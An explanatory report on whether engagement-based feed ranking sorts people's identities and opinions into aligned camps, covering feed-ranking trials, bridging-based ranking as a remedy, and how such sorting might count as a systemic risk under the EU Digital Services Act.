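Randomly assigning individuals to different feeds also hides effects that spread between people. If one participant's feed changes, their friends still see the old ranking, and creators still have the old incentives. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed on a platform. They expect the benefits would be larger, because less polarized users share less polarizing content and creators would adapt to the new ranking. They also could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, and this probably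 made the measured effect smaller.

These expectations concern hostility, and the direction of the effect on sorting is less certain. If Törnberg is right, a change that spreads widely shared posts across the country could make individual users less hostile while weakening the local differences that keep separate conflicts from dividing people along the same lines. A trial cannot test this if both groups remain connected to the same national network.

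### A trial that would measure sorting

A platform could compare engagement ranking, bridging-based ranking and a chronological feed by assigning each region or language community to one of them, so that friends and local creators mostly experience the same ranking. Before the trial, the researchers would publish a list of attributes, such as party, religion and views on several unrelated policies, and the answer categories for each. They would ask random samples of users the same questions before the trial and at least a year later.

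The main outcome would be the change in dependence between pairs of attributes. The researchers would also report the share of people who differ from one another on every question.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 60 percent of people give matching answers to two evenly split questions under one ranking and 65 percent do so under another, which corresponds to S values of 0.03 and 0.07. A trial that assigned people individually would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the figures were 60 and 61 percent, it would need about 37,000 per group. The small effects on hostility suggest that the smaller difference is more realistic. Questioning the same people twice would reduce these numbers, but assigning whole communities would increase them, because people in the same community tend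 to change together.

Another weakness of the design is that it works best when communities have little contact with each other, whereas Törnberg's mechanism acts through that contact. Assigning entire countries would help, but few are similar enough to compare, and a platform operates in a limited number of them.

### Bridging-based ranking as a remedy

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses the term "bridging systems" for systems that increase understanding and trust across divides while leaving room for productive conflict. One approach in a feed is to rank a post higher if people who normally disagree with each other both respond well to it, as a Nieman Lab article explains.

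In the example of the town, 80 percent of bypass supporters but only 20 percent of opponents like a post in favour of Sunday opening, and the reverse is true of a post against it. A ranker that scores each post by its approval in whichever camp likes it less gives both posts 20 percent. Because the scores are tied, the ranker can show everyone an equal mix, and the number of residents with mixed views rises from 20 to 23 in one round. If someone writes a post that 60 percent of each camp likes, perhaps suggesting that shops open only on Sunday mornings, it will rank first for everyone.

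In an October 2023 talk, *Probabilistic Foundations of Partisan (Un)Sorting*, Thorburn (2023) described this effect as "partisan unsorting". The talk concerned "commonality despite difference", the principle behind both Polis, a tool for finding points of agreement in large groups, and Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts. Thorburn said that unsorting is probably what bridging does across a population, but presented this link as work in progress. The 2024 paper's model later supported the idea.

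The remedy has limits even in theory. A ranker that bridges the divide over the bypass will not necessarily weaken a correlation between religion and region, so the choice of divide matters. Bridging may also change the balance of opinion. If the compromise on Sunday mornings wins over most of the town, sorting may fall, but campaigners on both sides could fairly say that the ranking favoured a third position.

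Of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, Diverse Approval is the closest to the 2024 proposal, which their paper cites in support of the ranker. Diverse Approval used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would like, whereas bridging systems such as Community Notes use real people's reactions. The 1,433 people assigned to this ranker showed no statistically significant fall in affective polarization, although the estimate was in that direction. They also spent significantly less time on X.

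Two rankers did reduce polarization significantly, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" by 0.042 standard deviations and "Add News" by 0.044. Neither selects posts by their approval across party lines. The first rates a post's tone and reasoning and penalizes toxic content. A version without the penalty had no significant effect, though the difference between the two versions was too small to be conclusive. The trial's polarization index combines feelings towards the parties with willingness to be friends with the other side's supporters, so even a clear success for Diverse Approval would not have shown whether people's opinions had become less sorted.

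## Does sorting count as a systemic risk under EU law, and how was the proposal received?

Sorting could count as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act (DSA) even though the experimental evidence that recommenders sort people is limited. The DSA requires the largest platforms to look for foreseeable harms as well as those that have already happened.

### What the Act requires

The duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of its population. Because the threshold is for the EU as a whole, a social network used by every adult in Ireland but nobody elsewhere would fall far below it, even if it sorted Irish society thoroughly. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators and the European Commission work together, based its second annual overview on risk reports from 23 platforms and two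 search engines above the threshold.

Article 34 requires these providers to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and also before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The compliance company Prighter, in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, reproduces the article's wording. Every assessment must cover four categories:

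- (a) the spread of illegal content;
- (b) negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination;
- (c) negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- (d) negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

Providers must consider whether and how the design of their recommenders influences any of these risks.

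Article 35 then requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, with particular regard for fundamental rights. The measures it lists include testing and adapting recommenders, so a switch to bridging-based ranking would qualify. Article 37 requires providers to pay for a yearly independent audit, and Article 42 requires them to publish their risk and audit reports. Article 40 lets approved outside researchers obtain platform data.

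### Where sorting would fit

The abstract of the 2024 paper addresses the people who carry out these assessments but does not name an Article 34 category. The harm it describes best fits category (c). The argument would be that engagement-based ranking, a feature of a recommender's design, increases sorting, and that the resulting conflict damages civic discourse and, in the worst case, public security.

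The law clearly covers ranking, since Article 34 names recommender design as a factor. Whether it also covers conflict linked to sorting depends on the harm being assessed. Violence plainly threatens public security, but the evidence linking it to sorting comes from civil wars. Hostility between parties is more realistic in most of the EU, but it is less clear how much of it counts as a negative effect on civic discourse.

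Category (b) fits less well, because sorting can increase without anyone losing a right. In the hypothetical town, 50 residents changed their minds about Sunday opening, 25 in each direction, and all remained as free as before.

The campaign group Liberties, in *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, proposes first identifying the characteristics of civic discourse that help a democracy work well, then the risks to them. An advocate of the sorting argument could claim that one such characteristic is the chance to find allies on one question among opponents on another. For elections, Liberties proposes a time-based method, because electoral risks surface in public debate during a particular period. Sorting that builds up over decades would be easy to miss with this method.

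### The Act does not name sorting

Sorting does not appear in Article 34, but the article covers "any" systemic risks, and its categories describe areas of harm without listing every mechanism that might cause it. "Rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps recommending more of the same kind of content, do not appear there either, yet the Commission has issued preliminary findings against TikTok over them.

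The comparison with rabbit holes is limited because the Commission tied them to users' mental health, which category (d) covers expressly. Sorting is a population-level condition that may or may not lead to a harm in category (c), and some sorting has benefits, such as giving voters a clearer choice between parties. A provider could therefore accept that its ranking increases sorting but deny that this is a risk.

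The Act offers no neutral way to resolve such a dispute. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that what counts as a risk under Article 34 is "highly contestable", because defining civic discourse, or measuring a platform's effect on it, requires value judgments. It gives the example of disinformation, where some people worried that EU commissioner Thierry Breton was encouraging companies to suppress politically objectionable content.

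This worry applies less to sorting, because a platform can try to reduce sorting without removing posts or deciding which side of an argument is right. But someone still has to choose the attributes and decide how much alignment is too much. A regulator that worried about alignment between religion and party, but not between income and party, would be making a political choice.

### Tracing the harm to one service

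Article 34 covers risks "stemming from" a provider's service and requires an assessment specific to that service. But sorting is a property of a whole population, whose members use several platforms and also watch television, talk to neighbours and move house.

Suppose half the town uses one app and half uses another, and each app starts with ten users who hold mixed views on the bypass and Sunday opening. A year later, the first app has five such users and the second has seven. The first app's ranking may be more harmful, but the app may also attract people who follow politics closely and would have adopted consistent views anyway. Some of the second app's users may also have changed their minds because of friends on the first. Neither the companies nor a regulator could work out each app's contribution from these figures.

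The Act requires providers to consider the severity and probability of "actual or foreseeable" effects, but it does not require a complete account of their causes. A provider would therefore have to judge whether its ranking makes harmful sorting more likely, which is easier than proving that it caused a conflict. Under Recital 90, which the European Board for Digital Services quotes, providers should base their assessments on the "best available information and scientific insights". A controlled comparison of rankings on one platform could provide such information.

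The comparison also needs a baseline. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), which starts from the DSA's four categories, points out that no timeline is neutral, not even a chronological one. Suppose a platform's ranking produces less sorting than a chronological feed but more than bridging-based ranking. The provider could claim that its ranking reduces the risk, while a critic could claim that it creates one. Article 34 does not specify which baseline to use.

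Annual assessments could also miss sorting because it changes slowly. On Bergeron-Boutin's measure, social sorting in the United States has risen by only about 0.002 a year. A survey of ordinary size could not detect a yearly change that small, so a provider could truthfully report no significant change every year while the long-term trend continued. Since providers need to keep an assessment's supporting documents for only three years, a later assessor might also lack the data for a longer comparison.

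Article 34 also requires providers to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including any specific to one member state. This is useful for assessing sorting, because a single EU-wide score could hide opposite patterns in different countries.

### Measuring sorting without profiling users

Many of the traits that matter most to the argument, including religion, ethnicity and political opinions, are sensitive personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organizations from processing such data, with exceptions including explicit consent and, under certain conditions, scientific research. A religion inferred from a user's clicks is also sensitive data, because it is still information about that person's religion. Profiling all of a platform's users this way to measure sorting would also create a new privacy risk, which belongs to category (b).

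Sorting can be measured without profiling every user, because the calculation needs only the number of people with each combination of attributes. A pollster could ask a sample of consenting users about their religion and politics, and give the platform only a table of totals. To compare two rankings, the pollster would also need to know which one each respondent had seen, but not what they had clicked on.

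With this method, people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse, and small numbers in a table can reveal individuals' views. If 99 residents of a town support both proposals and one opposes both, anyone who knows that the dissenter opposed the bypass can learn from the table that they also opposed the other proposal. Adding attributes makes such small groups more common, so more detailed measures of sorting are harder to publish safely.

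Article 40, as reproduced by Prighter, offers another route by letting a national regulator require a platform to give vetted researchers access to data for research that contributes to the "detection, identification and understanding" of systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain this process to researchers, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the technical conditions and procedures.

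If a regulator does not accept that sorting could be a systemic risk, researchers may be unable to get the data that would show whether it is one. The words "detection" and "identification" favour the researchers, because they imply that a risk can be studied before it has been established.

Researchers also have less access to data than they would want. They could ask for the results of ranking tests that a platform has already run, but Article 40 does not oblige the platform to run new ones. The Commission and the regulator in a provider's home country can separately require the provider to explain how its recommenders work and how it tested them. They could use this power to find out whether the provider had ever looked for effects on sorting.

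### How platforms and regulators use the category

The Board's 2026 report has a section on civic discourse and elections, but its opening chapter concentrates on protecting minors. In that chapter, the Board links recommenders designed to maximize engagement to compulsive use and to the amplification of content that could harm minors' mental health. It also observes that engagement-based business models can lead providers to make design choices that worsen systemic risks. The 2024 paper makes a similar claim about engagement-based ranking, but it focuses on the structure of society.

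The Board does not offer its report as guidance on compliance or endorse any of the mitigation measures it describes. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, argues that the Board should examine providers' assessments critically and draw on in-depth work by academics and civil society. The Board could then consider academic proposals such as the sorting paper. It already consults outside sources, and its second report has an annex of studies by independent experts and other organizations.

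Two civil society groups, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), have reviewed the platforms' own reports. They found very little data in the first round on whether mitigation measures worked, and called for a more consistent framework so that outsiders could compare assessments. Their *From First to Second Iteration* examines how the first two rounds dealt with civic discourse and elections. One of its four benchmarks is whether a platform treats a risk as structural or as a result of misuse.

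This distinction matters for sorting because the mechanism that the 2024 paper models does not require anyone to spread lies or run fake accounts. Every post can be lawful and sincere, and the ranking can work as its designers intended. A provider that looks only for disinformation campaigns and other misuse would find nothing wrong.

An audit under Article 37 might not expose the gap either. Auditors check whether a provider has met its obligations and do not measure changes in society themselves. An auditor could object to an assessment that left out sorting only after concluding that a diligent provider should have included it.

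### TikTok and the rabbit holes

TikTok's case shows how the European Commission reviews a recommender under the Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the Commission objected that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. The findings concern both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it.

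TikTok had already discussed the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, calling it "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that personalized recommendations may narrow what users see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even when each video complies with its rules. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models" that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on potentially problematic themes.

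TikTok grouped this risk with others under "Online Engagement Risks" and rated the group as a whole. It rated severity as medium-high, probability as likely, and the risk remaining after mitigation as medium. Isola objects that the report contains little about what users see after a first video, or about how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok supported the final rating with figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so those figures cannot be used to judge whether it works.

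That assessment sets out TikTok's position before the Commission announced its findings. TikTok can contest these preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

Isola's criticism would apply equally to an assessment of sorting, because counts of removed posts don't measure the effects of the posts that remain. But a remedy for rabbit holes would not necessarily reduce sorting. Suppose an app shows each resident 50 videos on 50 different subjects, including Sunday opening. No theme repeats, so a dispersion model would have nothing to correct. But if supporters of the bypass see a video for Sunday opening and opponents see one against it, the videos could still align opinions on the two issues. Conversely, an app that showed everyone the same 50 gloomy videos could harm their mental health without sorting them.

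An assessor can detect a rabbit hole by examining the sequence of videos one person sees, but detecting sorting requires comparing people and having information about their views or identities, which viewing records may not contain. The TikTok case therefore supports the general point that a provider can breach the Act through how it ranks permitted content, but it does not show that the Commission would treat a change in the structure of society as a harm.

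### The response to the paper

The 2024 paper has received little response. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted one work citing it as of July 2025, though its counts rely on reference lists submitted by publishers and can miss policy reports and preprints. The 2026 trial by Stray and colleagues cites the paper, but Thorburn is one of those colleagues, so the citation reflects continued work on the same line of research more than independent uptake. Published criticism of the legal argument is hard to find, and so is any sign that a regulator has adopted it.

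Thorburn has continued to work on policy. His Knight-Georgetown Institute profile, *Luke Thorburn*, lists him as a contributor to *Better Feeds*, the institute's report on recommender design, and describes his research as particularly concerned with the risk that recommenders escalate conflict. In *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, Cooper and Chapman present that report and a companion brief for EU policymakers as a practical guide to implementing the DSA. They argue that regulators need to go beyond disclosures and default settings by influencing how companies design recommenders and assess them over time. A study of sorting would need assessment over time, but their proposals concern recommenders in general.

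According to the same profile, Thorburn has advised Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on recommender systems. Ofcom enforces the UK's own online safety law, so this work would not directly affect how the EU interprets Article 34.
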